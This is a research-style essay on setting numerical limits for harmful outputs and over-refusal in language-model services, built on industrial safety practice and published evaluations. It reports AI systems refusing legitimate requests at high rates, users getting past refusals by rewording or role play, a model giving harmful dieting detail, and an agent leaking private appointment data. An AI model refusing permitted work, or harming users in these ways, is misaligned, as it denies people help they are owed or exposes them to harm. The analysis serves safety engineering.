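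Other evidence is mixed. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% wanted an AI system's error rate to match that of the best-performing dermatologist. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, ranked different ways of deciding on further treatment. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little to them compared with the error rate and whether the result was checked. They were almost equally happy with a human or an AI as the checker.

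People are also bad at predicting what they will tolerate. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, British radiology staff expected to accept a tool that flagged too many healthy chest X-rays, because they preferred false alarms to missed disease. Once they had used it, few found the number of false alarms acceptable. A deployer that surveys users before launch should survey them again a few months later.

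There is also a case for demanding less from AI than from people. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standard* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) defends a lower standard of accuracy for medical AI, drawing on cost-effectiveness and speed. A slightly less accurate answer tonight can do more good than a more accurate one in three weeks, at least if the patient is getting worse.

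The tolerable failure rate depends heavily on what users would do without the service. If a health line replaces a nurse on the telephone, the nurse's error rate is the obvious comparison. If most callers would otherwise search the web or do nothing, a service that makes more errors than a nurse could still reduce harm overall. A deployer can't just assume the alternative that makes its service look better. It could ask a sample of users what they would have done, and it should check whether the service is drawing people away from doctors.

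Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety threshold. They write mainly about military systems, but their argument applies generally. AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures, so an equal average error rate doesn't make the risk equal. A nurse who is unsure may ask a colleague, while a model may give a wrong dose with no sign of doubt. Colleagues also learn which cases a particular nurse finds difficult. The objection is persuasive for severe harms, where a few strange errors could matter more than the average, but weaker for routine work that someone checks.

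For a tool that professionals use, the relevant comparison is between their work with and without it. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated clinicians who sometimes accept wrong advice. To keep their final error rate below 10%, novices doing complex tasks needed a tool that was right 89.4% of the time, while experienced clinicians doing simple tasks needed only 80.6%. The simulation used data on how people outside nursing rely on AI, so the exact figures are illustrative, but they show why two groups of users may need different limits for the same tool.

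### Other models

A deployer can also compare a model with its competitors. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chat systems with prompts in 12 categories of hazard and counts the responses that violate its standard. A system earns the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violations. On the 12,000 private prompts of the official English test, that means fewer than 12. The other grades depend on a reference system:

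| Grade | Violating responses compared with the reference system |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

A relative grade can change while the system stays the same. A system with violations in 2.9% of its responses earns "Good" if the reference system's rate is 2%, but only "Fair" if MLCommons switches to a reference system with a rate of 1%. Even the 0.1% threshold for the top grade doesn't establish how much harm is tolerable, because the rate is measured on hazardous test prompts rather than real traffic and the threshold doesn't depend on how badly anyone could be hurt. Each test uses one prompt and one response, so harm that builds up over a conversation doesn't affect the grade. Only violations count, so a system that refused everything would earn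 "Excellent".

Developers publish similar comparisons between their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, contains the results below. The first percentage in each cell is for the model alone, and the second is for the model with the system prompt used in Anthropic's consumer service.

| Model | Harmful prompts that led to harmful responses | Benign prompts refused |
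|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% / 1.46% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% / 1.21% | 0.35% / 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% / 0.80% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% / 1.49% | 0.01% / 0.49% |

With the system prompt, Sonnet 5 gave the fewest harmful responses but refused about three times as many benign requests as the other models. A deployer can't judge from a ranking whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Anthropic calls Opus 5's overall performance broadly comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but without the system prompt, Opus 5's rate of harmful responses was 44% higher than Opus 4.8's. A developer that compares each model only with the last one could lower its standards slightly with every release.

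The average also doesn't show where the harm occurs. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lower score mainly to conversations about illegal drugs and disordered eating, in which the model sometimes gave too much practical detail, including numerical targets tailored to the user. These failures would matter far more to an eating-disorder charity than to a software company.

Published scores may bear little relation to the service users receive. In the table, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests when tested without the system prompt or Anthropic's production safeguards. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, after its classifiers mistook science questions for dangerous biology or cybersecurity. In Anthropic's early data, quoted by Interconnects, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to the weaker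 substitute model. All three figures can be correct because they cover different requests and sets of safeguards.

Comparing a model with others is most useful for judging whether its risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because it gives evidence of what is practicable. If another model costs about the same and produces half as many harmful outputs on the deployer's own traffic, the deployer needs a good reason not to switch. But even the best available model may be too dangerous for the service.

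### Law and standards

For most language model services, laws and standards require organisations to manage risk but don't set a numerical limit. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management system for AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants or triaging emergency patients. The provider, which under the Act can be the deployer, must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't specify those thresholds. Article 9 doesn't apply to many ordinary chatbots, such as a shop's support assistant, because they aren't classed as high-risk.

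The Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and its obligations for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Article 9 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

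ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer's top management to set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer must then write the resulting criteria into a plan for each device. The standard doesn't prescribe acceptable levels. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance either. It recommends that organisations determine and document their own, taking account of the law and the setting.

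This flexibility lets a rule cover very different products, but it also lets a company comply with a lenient number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises AI standards for focusing almost entirely on process and proposes standards that specify what a system must be shown to achieve before deployment. Someone would still have to choose the acceptable failure rate, and the paper argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should choose it.

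### Who may decide

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that democratic deliberation should determine how much harm to human life is acceptable. They draw on Starr's view that technologists in a democracy should measure the risk and leave elected representatives, regulators and the public to weigh it against the benefits. In their view, AI companies have taken over that decision because governments have not set thresholds, and a company that profits from deploying a system has a reason to choose a lenient threshold.

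HSE's limits went through such deliberation. In 1986, after a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in 1988, published the comments it received, and revised the document in 1992 after a second inquiry examined it. Even then, HSE wrote that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a matter for Parliament and the public.

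AI companies have explained their choices much less fully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies that 12 companies had published on catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company stated what probability of such harm it would tolerate, and none documented a process for choosing its tolerance.

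Some policies also tied safeguards to competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if another developer released equally dangerous capabilities without them, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let the whole industry weaken its standards. The scores reflect written commitments in 2025, which may differ from practice, and concern disasters rather than the everyday harms most deployers face. Even so, a deployer can't expect its provider's policy to contain a tolerable level of harm that it can adopt.

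The argument for letting deployers choose is that the right failure rate depends on details they know best. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers might accept a rate of invented citations in an exploratory research memo that would be unacceptable in a court brief. People surveyed in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) also demanded significantly higher accuracy from AI at work than in their personal lives, although the survey recorded stated preferences rather than behaviour. A legislature could hardly set a separate number for every such use. A single number would be too strict for some services and too lenient for others, and waiting for the legislature to set one would leave services already in use without any limit.

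Despite its knowledge, the deployer has a conflict of interest, because it receives the revenue and saves the cost of extra safeguards while users and sometimes strangers suffer the harm. HSE's framework divides responsibility reasonably. Public bodies set the outer limits, each company works out how much further it can reduce the risks it creates, and a regulator can challenge the result. Governments should also set the outer limit for severe harms from language models, such as deaths, but the deployer can reasonably decide alone on minor ones, such as a wrong delivery date.

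Until governments set those limits, a deployer has to choose provisional ones. The health line's deployer might start from HSE's boundary of a 1 in a million risk of death per user per year, compare the resulting limit with the failure rate of the nurses the line replaces, and then apply ALARP. The deployer's board should approve the figure, since the engineers who must meet it have an interest in a lenient one. The deployer should publish the figure and the reasons for it before testing the model, and give patients and independent clinicians a chance to object before launch.

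## From tolerable harm to a maximum rate of harmful output

Suppose the health line's board will tolerate one serious harm a year. The engineers need to turn that limit into a failure rate they can test the service against. The conversion takes one division per hazard, so the deployer has to list the hazards first.

### Listing the hazards

A deployer can draft a first list of possible harms by asking who uses the service, what they ask, what they do with the answer, and what actions the system can take. The health line's users include parents of sick babies and people who have already decided not to see a doctor. They ask about symptoms and doses, and many will act on the answer within minutes without checking it. If the deployer also lets the model book appointments, it could book one for next week when the user needs an ambulance.

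A more systematic search can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers apply to aircraft and self-driving cars. It suits language models better than the HAZOP studies used in chemical plants, which look for deviations in quantities such as pressure that a conversation doesn't have. STPA treats a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, software or organisations, and looks for ways their actions could cause harm even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

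Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

1. List everyone the system could affect, the losses they could suffer and the hazards that could lead to those losses. Turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the service directs every user with a possible heart attack to urgent care".
2. Map who or what enforces each constraint, and what feedback they receive.
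3. For each action a controller takes, ask whether a hazard could arise if the action were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, prolonged or cut short.
4. Work out why that might happen, and revise the design.

On the health line, one such action is directing a user to urgent care. This action is missing if the model talks only about indigestion, wrong if it suggests a pharmacist, and badly timed if it first asks six questions about diet. It is cut short if the model recommends an ambulance but gives way when the user says he would rather wait until morning. A test that only checks for the word "ambulance" would miss the last two failures.

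Hong and colleagues tried the method on a seemingly harmless chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 145 possible losses to 20 groups of people, and 1,159 hazards that they merged into 50. Analysing the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They said they would otherwise have missed the hazard that the assistant might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. Other hazards, such as poor personalisation, have little to do with safety, so people still have to decide which ones matter. The team designed controls for only three of the 50.

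A model has more ways to cause harm when it can act. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) describes a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. This happens even though each tool works properly and nobody attacks the system.

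The team derived from this hazard a requirement to keep private details out of notifications, and then a rule that software outside the model can enforce: data marked private may not go into an email to anyone not entitled to see it. In a formal model of the system with such rules in force, the leak could not occur in any of the sequences of steps covered. A deployer that can rule out a hazard this way doesn't need to set a failure rate for it. But the guarantee depends on correct privacy labels, and no comparable rule can ensure that free-text medical advice is right. Doshi and colleagues also considered only assistants with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for general-purpose ones.

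The software around the model also has hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards include an unlogged model call, two outputs attributed to different model versions, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. An unlogged call would matter to the health line too, because staff can't count failures in conversations they have no record of.

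### Severity classes

After listing the hazards, the deployer has to sort them by how much harm they could do. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf (2022) found the standard severity categories too narrow for the harms language models can cause, and proposed new ones while analysing OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The framework combines a hazard's severity with one of five probability levels, from "frequent" to "improbable", to give it a risk index. The deployer can use this index to decide which hazards to deal with first, but a level such as "improbable" needs a numerical value before it can be used to set a failure rate.

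Medical researchers often rate harm on a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* describes raters using it to judge a model's medical answers. The researchers treated the ratings as subjective, partly because they had no specific use of the model in mind. A deployer does have a specific use in mind and knows, for example, whether a nurse will read the answer before the patient does.

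Severity classes are necessary because two errors that count equally in a test can have very different consequences. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models extract the content of air traffic control instructions. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to lose or misread each kind of information. The researchers used these ratings to give the altitude and the aircraft's call sign a weight of 1, a radio frequency 0.4, and the name of the controller to contact 0.2.

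In one of their examples, a model writes "Singapore tower" where the instruction was to contact "Singapore ground". In another, it writes flight level 250 for 240, which puts the aircraft about 1,000 feet too high. Each answer contains one mistake. A weighted average gives them scores of 0.92 and 0.68, so the wrong altitude still looks like a fairly good answer. The researchers therefore used a second score, which is approximately:

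score ≈ 0.00001^(share of the total weight that the model got wrong)

The wrong controller accounts for 8% of the weight in its instruction and gives a score of 0.39, while the wrong altitude accounts for 32% and gives a score of 0.02. Getting the minor details right can no longer make up for the wrong altitude. This score also correlated better with controllers' own judgements of acceptability (0.68) than the usual accuracy measure did (0.44).

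The choice of score can change which model looks best. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested models on instructions for ground control at Changi Airport. On a risk-weighted average, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.69 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.68. When any error in the action or a critical detail reduced an instruction's score to zero, Gemini fell to 0.25 and GPT-5.1 to 0.42.

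None of these scores is a failure rate for live traffic. The weights in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* express relative importance, not the probability of an accident. The benchmark also tests whether models can judge if a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. This test has 100 examples of each of ten types, seven of which are errors, so 70% of the examples contain an error. The researchers warn against using this balanced set to estimate how often errors occur in practice.

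In the same test, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus were almost equally good at extracting instructions, but GPT-4o mini underrated the risk in 45.9% of the examples and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%. A deployer that uses a model like GPT-4o mini to sort failures by severity could therefore conclude that its service is much safer than it is.

Medical studies also show how much a total failure rate can mislead. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained something unsupported, most often a citation they could not verify, but only 13.0% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Overall rates ranged from 73% to 100% across the models, but rates of errors that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. The researchers defined the severity tiers themselves, and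 45 of the questions mentioned something invented, such as a non-existent appliance, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which covers painful nerve damage from diabetes, 28 of 300 answers were unsafe, but the reviewers classed only six as major. A deployer that treated all 28 as severe would overestimate the number of severe failures almost fivefold.

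Looking only for false statements could also lead to underestimating harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultation cases and found that following their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so the health line's list of hazards should include harmful omissions.

### The formula

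For each hazard and severity class, the deployer can now calculate:

maximum failure rate per demand = tolerable harms per year / (conversations per year × share that are demands × chance that a bad answer causes harm)

The denominator is the number of harms the service would cause in a year if it mishandled every demand. The same division gives the required probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a valve. For the service, the correct answer is the safety function.

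Suppose the health line has 2,000,000 conversations a year, and users describe a medical emergency in 0.5% of them, or 10,000. If a mishandled emergency has a 5% chance of causing death or permanent injury, mishandling all of them would cause 500 such harms. The board tolerates one a year, so the maximum failure rate is 1/500, or 0.2%. At that rate, the service would mishandle 20 emergencies a year, and one on average would end in serious harm. An assistant that mishandled one emergency in ten would have a failure rate 50 times the maximum.

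The same failures can cause lesser harms, so the deployer repeats the calculation for each severity class. The figures below are again invented.

| Harm from a mishandled emergency | Tolerable per year | Chance per mishandled emergency | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| A hospital stay that prompt care would have avoided | 10 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Hours of avoidable pain | 100 | 60% | 1.7% |

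The lowest rate applies, which here is 0.2%. With different tolerances, the limit could come from one of the milder harms.

This calculation gives emergencies the board's entire allowance of tolerable harm. If wrong doses and bad advice about pregnancy can also kill, the deployer has to divide that allowance among all three hazards. With equal shares, the limit for emergencies falls to about 0.07%. Skipping this step would repeat the mistake that Beedle found in chemical plants, where companies applied a limit meant for all hazards together to each one separately.

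### A limit for the person in danger

Suppose a shop's support assistant has the same number of conversations, the same 5% chance of harm and the same tolerance of one harm a year, but customers describe a medical emergency in only 0.005% of conversations, or 100 a year. Mishandling all of them would cause five serious harms a year, so the formula gives a maximum failure rate of 1/5, or 20%.

| | Health line | Shop |
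|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a year | 10,000 | 100 |
| Maximum failure rate | 0.2% | 20% |
| Mishandled emergencies allowed | 20 | 20 |
| Expected serious harms | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of serious harm to a person in an emergency | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Both services cause the same total harm, but the risk to the person in danger is very different. If a customer is asking the shop about a delivery when her father collapses, and she types that into the chat, she has a one in five chance of a bad answer, however rarely the shop's other customers have emergencies.

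Averaging the risk over all customers would hide the problem. If the shop has a million customers, one death a year gives an average risk of one in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The deployer needs a limit for someone who actually has an emergency:

maximum failure rate per demand = tolerable risk to that person per year / (that person's demands per year × chance that a bad answer causes harm)

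HSE's upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. If the person has one emergency in the year and we cautiously count every serious harm as a death, the maximum failure rate is 0.0001 / 0.05, or 0.2%. The shop should use the lower of its two results, so its limit falls from 20% to 0.2%. The health line's limit also happens to be 0.2% with the chosen figures. For a user with heart disease who describes four emergencies a year, the limit would be 0.05%.

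Holding a shop to the same standard as a medical service is less demanding than it may seem, because the shop's assistant has a much easier task. It only has to recognise a possible emergency and tell the customer to call an ambulance, not tell a heart attack from indigestion. Engineers routinely accept weaker safeguards against rarer hazards, but adding an instruction to the system prompt takes almost no effort, so the ALARP principle would require it even if the shop were already below its limit. The shop could argue for a higher limit on the grounds that most people will call an ambulance whatever a shopping assistant tells them. If it had evidence that a bad answer causes harm only 1% of the time, its limit would rise to 1%.

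### Which input matters most

In the first formula, doubling the tolerable harm doubles the permitted failure rate, and doubling any of the three numbers in the denominator halves it. The input the deployer knows least precisely therefore adds the most uncertainty to the result. The next table gives plausible ranges for the health line, changing one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Maximum failure rate | Spread |
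|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per year | 1.8 to 2.2 million | 0.22% to 0.18% | 1.2-fold |
| Share that are emergencies | 0.2% to 1% | 0.5% to 0.1% | 5-fold |
| Chance that a bad answer causes harm | 0.5% to 20% | 2% to 0.05% | 40-fold |
| Tolerable harms per year | 0.5 to 2 | 0.1% to 0.4% | 4-fold |

The last row is a choice for the board that more research won't settle. If the errors in the other three rows are independent and their ranges are equally cautious, the chance of harm contributes about 84% of the variance in the limit on a logarithmic scale, the share of emergencies 16%, and the number of conversations almost nothing. The limit would be 5.6% with all three at their most favourable values and 0.02% with all three at their least favourable.

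The chance of harm is hard to estimate partly because it depends on both whether the user follows the bad answer and whether following it causes harm. If half of users follow it and a tenth of those suffer serious harm, the combined chance is 5%. Published severity ratings usually cover only the harm from following the answer. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, a nurse rated the harm that would result if a patient followed a chatbot's answer, using only five question-and-answer pairs. The health line could have several clinicians rate a few hundred of its bad answers. It could also ask users what they did next, since some will have ignored the answer and others will have phoned a relative who told them to go to hospital.

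The design of the service also affects how much a person can do to avert the harm. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) classifies uses of language models by the impact of an error and by how independently the model works. It relates the model's independence to controllability, one of the ratings in the car industry's standard. If a nurse reviews each answer before the user receives it, fewer bad answers will reach users. The deployer can count the nurse's review as lowering either the failure rate or the chance that a bad answer causes harm, but not both.

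If the range stays wide, the deployer should use the pessimistic end for severe harms. For the health line, that means 0.05% instead of 0.2%. This gives the deployer a reason to pay for better evidence, since a narrower range could justify a higher limit.

### Estimating demand

The share of conversations that are demands is easier to measure, because the deployer has the conversations. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also gave estimates for psychosis, mania and suicide.

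Platformer converted the percentages of users into head counts. Based on 800 million weekly users, it calculated that 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the percentages had not changed, the counts would have been about 630,000 and 1.35 million. The categories overlap, so adding the counts together would count some people twice.

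The formula uses the share of conversations, which neither of OpenAI's measures provides. A single conversation about suicide may contain thirty relevant messages, and one person may have several such conversations in a week. A demand can also span more than one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who give subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation, then make a related request in another that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about such signs for use in later conversations. A deployer that counts each conversation separately would miss some of these demands.

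ChatGPT's figures are a starting point for a deployer with no data of its own, but users of a debt advice or student counselling service may be in distress far more often than ChatGPT's users. After launch, the deployer can have staff read a random sample of conversations. If 0.5% of the health line's conversations involve emergencies, a sample of 20,000 will contain about 100, enough to estimate the share to within about a fifth of its value. A sample of the same size from the shop would probably contain one emergency or none.

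For rarer demands, the deployer can run a classifier over all its traffic and correct the count for the classifier's errors. With *q* for the share of conversations it flags, *s* for the share of real demands it catches and *f* for the share of other conversations it wrongly flags:

share that are demands = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the classifier flags 1% of the health line's conversations and catches 90% of emergencies. The true share of emergencies is 0.56% if it wrongly flags 0.5% of other conversations, and 0.22% if it wrongly flags 0.8%. This difference of 0.3 percentage points in the false alarm rate changes the maximum failure rate from about 0.18% to about 0.45%.

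### Scores on hard cases

OpenAI also published how often its models' responses met its standards in difficult test conversations. These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, so multiplying them by the user numbers could be misleading. For example, an updated version of GPT-5 scored 91% on suicide and self-harm. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.35 million users would suggest that ChatGPT mishandles about 120,000 people with suicidal plans or intent every week.

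That figure would have the same flaw as the national totals from Mengesha and colleagues, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. Suppose 10% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as those in the test, and the model fails in 9% of those hard conversations but in only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 1.35%, so the multiplication overstates the failures almost sevenfold. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to replace these invented ones.

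The units don't match either. A test response fails if it doesn't fully meet OpenAI's standards, so a failure may be anything from a missing helpline number to encouragement of self-harm. The clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The user estimate is a count of people with possible signs of risk, including some false positives, and doesn't show how many responses each person received.

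Selected cases can also distort comparisons between models. The table compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, using OpenAI's test scores and its estimates of the change in real traffic.

| Subject | August score | October score | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
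| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

For two of the three subjects, the improvement was larger on the test than in real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the tests were built around cases that its existing models handled badly, which probably explains the difference. An older model will do poorly on a collection of its own failures, so almost any change to it will look like progress.

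In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. Without the starting rates, a deployer can't work out how many failures remain, and so can't use these percentages in the formula.

Hard cases can still contribute to an estimate if the deployer knows how common they are. The deployer can divide real demands into types, such as those in which users name their symptoms plainly, play them down, or mention them halfway through another question. It then measures the failure rate on a random sample of each type, multiplies each rate by that type's share of demands, and adds the results. It can test difficult types more heavily without distorting the total, as long as the cases within each type come from real traffic and were not picked because a model got them wrong.

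## Setting a ceiling on over-refusal

A deployer could meet every limit in the previous section by making its service refuse almost everything, so it also needs to limit how often the service fails to answer a legitimate request. The industrial counterpart is the spurious trip, in which a safety function acts when nothing is wrong. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a detector mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire.

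IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) reports that engineers often ignore this requirement and focus on the probability of failure on demand. The standards offer no formula for the spurious trip rate.

The omission matters because adding protection can make spurious trips more frequent. Suppose a pipeline has two shut-off valves in a row. Either can stop the flow in an emergency, but can also close by mistake. If each closes by mistake once in ten years, the pair will interrupt the flow about twice in that time. Two filters that can each block a message have the same drawback, unless they wrongly block the same messages. Engineers often install three sensors and shut the plant down only when two agree, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause nor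 prevent a shutdown.

Ye gives three reasons to limit spurious trips, and they apply only partly to refusals. Operators lose trust in the safeguard and bypass it, people make mistakes while investigating and restarting the plant, and the plant loses production.

### Bypassed safeguards

People often bypass safeguards on machines. EUROGIP's *Handling of machine safety devices in question* (2022) describes a German survey of 840 workplace safety specialists, which found tampering on more than a quarter of machines. An older study, cited in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), found that people had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. Neither figure shows how much of the bypassing was a reaction to false alarms.

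Chatbot users can't switch off a filter, but they can reword a request until it gets through. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users did after a refusal in real conversations with 15 models. The method relies on a model sometimes refusing a prompt and sometimes answering it. For example, GPT-4 Turbo received the same request for an invented episode based on the film *Encanto* in ten conversations and refused it in nine. By comparing conversations with similar opening prompts, Kireyev estimated how much the refusal itself changed the chance that the user would send another message.

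Thirteen estimates were precise enough to use, including two each for some models that served two samples of users. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the damage for some models, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever reply they get. Koala-13b users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but once Kireyev controlled for the content of the prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could be chance.

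Most users who continued after a refusal still wanted the same thing. Excluding empty messages, 58% of their next messages repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to get round the refusal with tactics such as role play. After an answer, only 6.5% used such tactics. The first reason for limiting spurious trips therefore applies fairly well to refusals. If a service often refuses legitimate requests, ordinary users have a reason to learn the same tricks as attackers.

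The study didn't separate needless refusals from proper ones, so some of the refusals it counted were presumably warranted. It covered only prompts with some sign of risk, and it measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation, not whether they came back the next day. The conversations came from research platforms popular with enthusiasts and testers, and the latest date from July 2025. The effect also varied between groups of users. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points in general traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. A deployer would do better to apply the method to its own logs than to borrow these figures, and labelling the refusals costs only about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

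### Restarts and lost production

The second reason hardly applies to chatbots. CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. The estimate rests on data from the early 1990s, but the explanation still holds: workers have to carry out many unfamiliar steps while the plant is in an unusual state. After a refusal, a chatbot user only has to type another message. Rewording the question can still cause trouble, however. If a filter blocks a question about an overdose, the user may resend it without the drug's name, and the model will then answer without the most important fact.

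A chatbot refusing a legitimate question is like a refinery losing production, except that the user bears the loss and the deployer may never notice. A refinery's owner loses money when it stops and finds out within minutes. Some users will leave a chatbot that refuses them, but Kireyev found no clear effect in almost half of the estimates, so a deployer can't rely on falling usage to reveal the problem. A written ceiling is therefore more important for a chatbot than for a refinery.

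### No safe state

A plant usually has a safe state, such as a closed valve or a stopped motor. IEC 61508 therefore classes a spurious trip as a "safe failure". There are exceptions even in industry. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and a valve that closes by mistake on the outlet of a production separator (a vessel that separates oil, gas and water).

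For a language model, these exceptions are part of normal use. A person with chest pain is already in danger when she opens the chat, and a refusal leaves her in danger. The same refusal would do little harm to someone who could ask a doctor instead, but the model may have little information about the user's circumstances. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, makes the general point that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

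The deployer should therefore list refusal as a hazard and calculate a limit for it, just as it does for harmful answers.

### A ceiling for emergencies

Users of the health line describe 10,000 emergencies a year. Suppose a refusal in an emergency has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. This is lower than the 5% assumed for a bad answer, because someone who gets no answer at least knows that she still needs one, while someone who hears that it is probably indigestion may go to bed. Refusing all 10,000 would cause 100 serious harms. If the board tolerates one a year:

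maximum refusal rate in emergencies = 1 / (10,000 × 0.01) = 1%

At that ceiling, the service would refuse 100 people in an emergency each year, and one on average would suffer serious harm.

This calculation gives refusals the whole tolerable harm, which the previous section had already given to bad answers. A service that reached both limits, with bad answers in 0.2% of emergencies and refusals in 1%, would cause two serious harms a year. If one is the limit for both together, and *h* and *r* are the shares of emergencies that end in a bad answer and a refusal, the service must satisfy:

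500*h* + 100*r* ≤ 1

Splitting the harm equally between bad answers and refusals allows bad answers in 0.1% of emergencies and refusals in 0.5%. The board could choose a different split, but it can't treat refusals as harmless.

The shop's assistant again needs a limit for the person in danger, because the formula for total harm would permit a refusal rate of 100%. There are only 100 emergencies a year, and refusing all of them would cause one serious harm. HSE's upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. If we again count every serious harm as a death, the highest acceptable refusal rate for someone with one emergency a year is 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%.

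The 1% chance of harm is a guess, and the ceiling is inversely proportional to it. If the chance were 5%, the ceiling would fall to 0.2%. To improve the estimate, the deployer needs to know what people would do without an answer. The *NHS 111 Patient Experience Survey for October 2025 to March 2026 inclusive* (2026) includes similar information about England's urgent care telephone line: what callers would have done if the line had not been available. The deployer could also ask some of the users it refused what they actually did.

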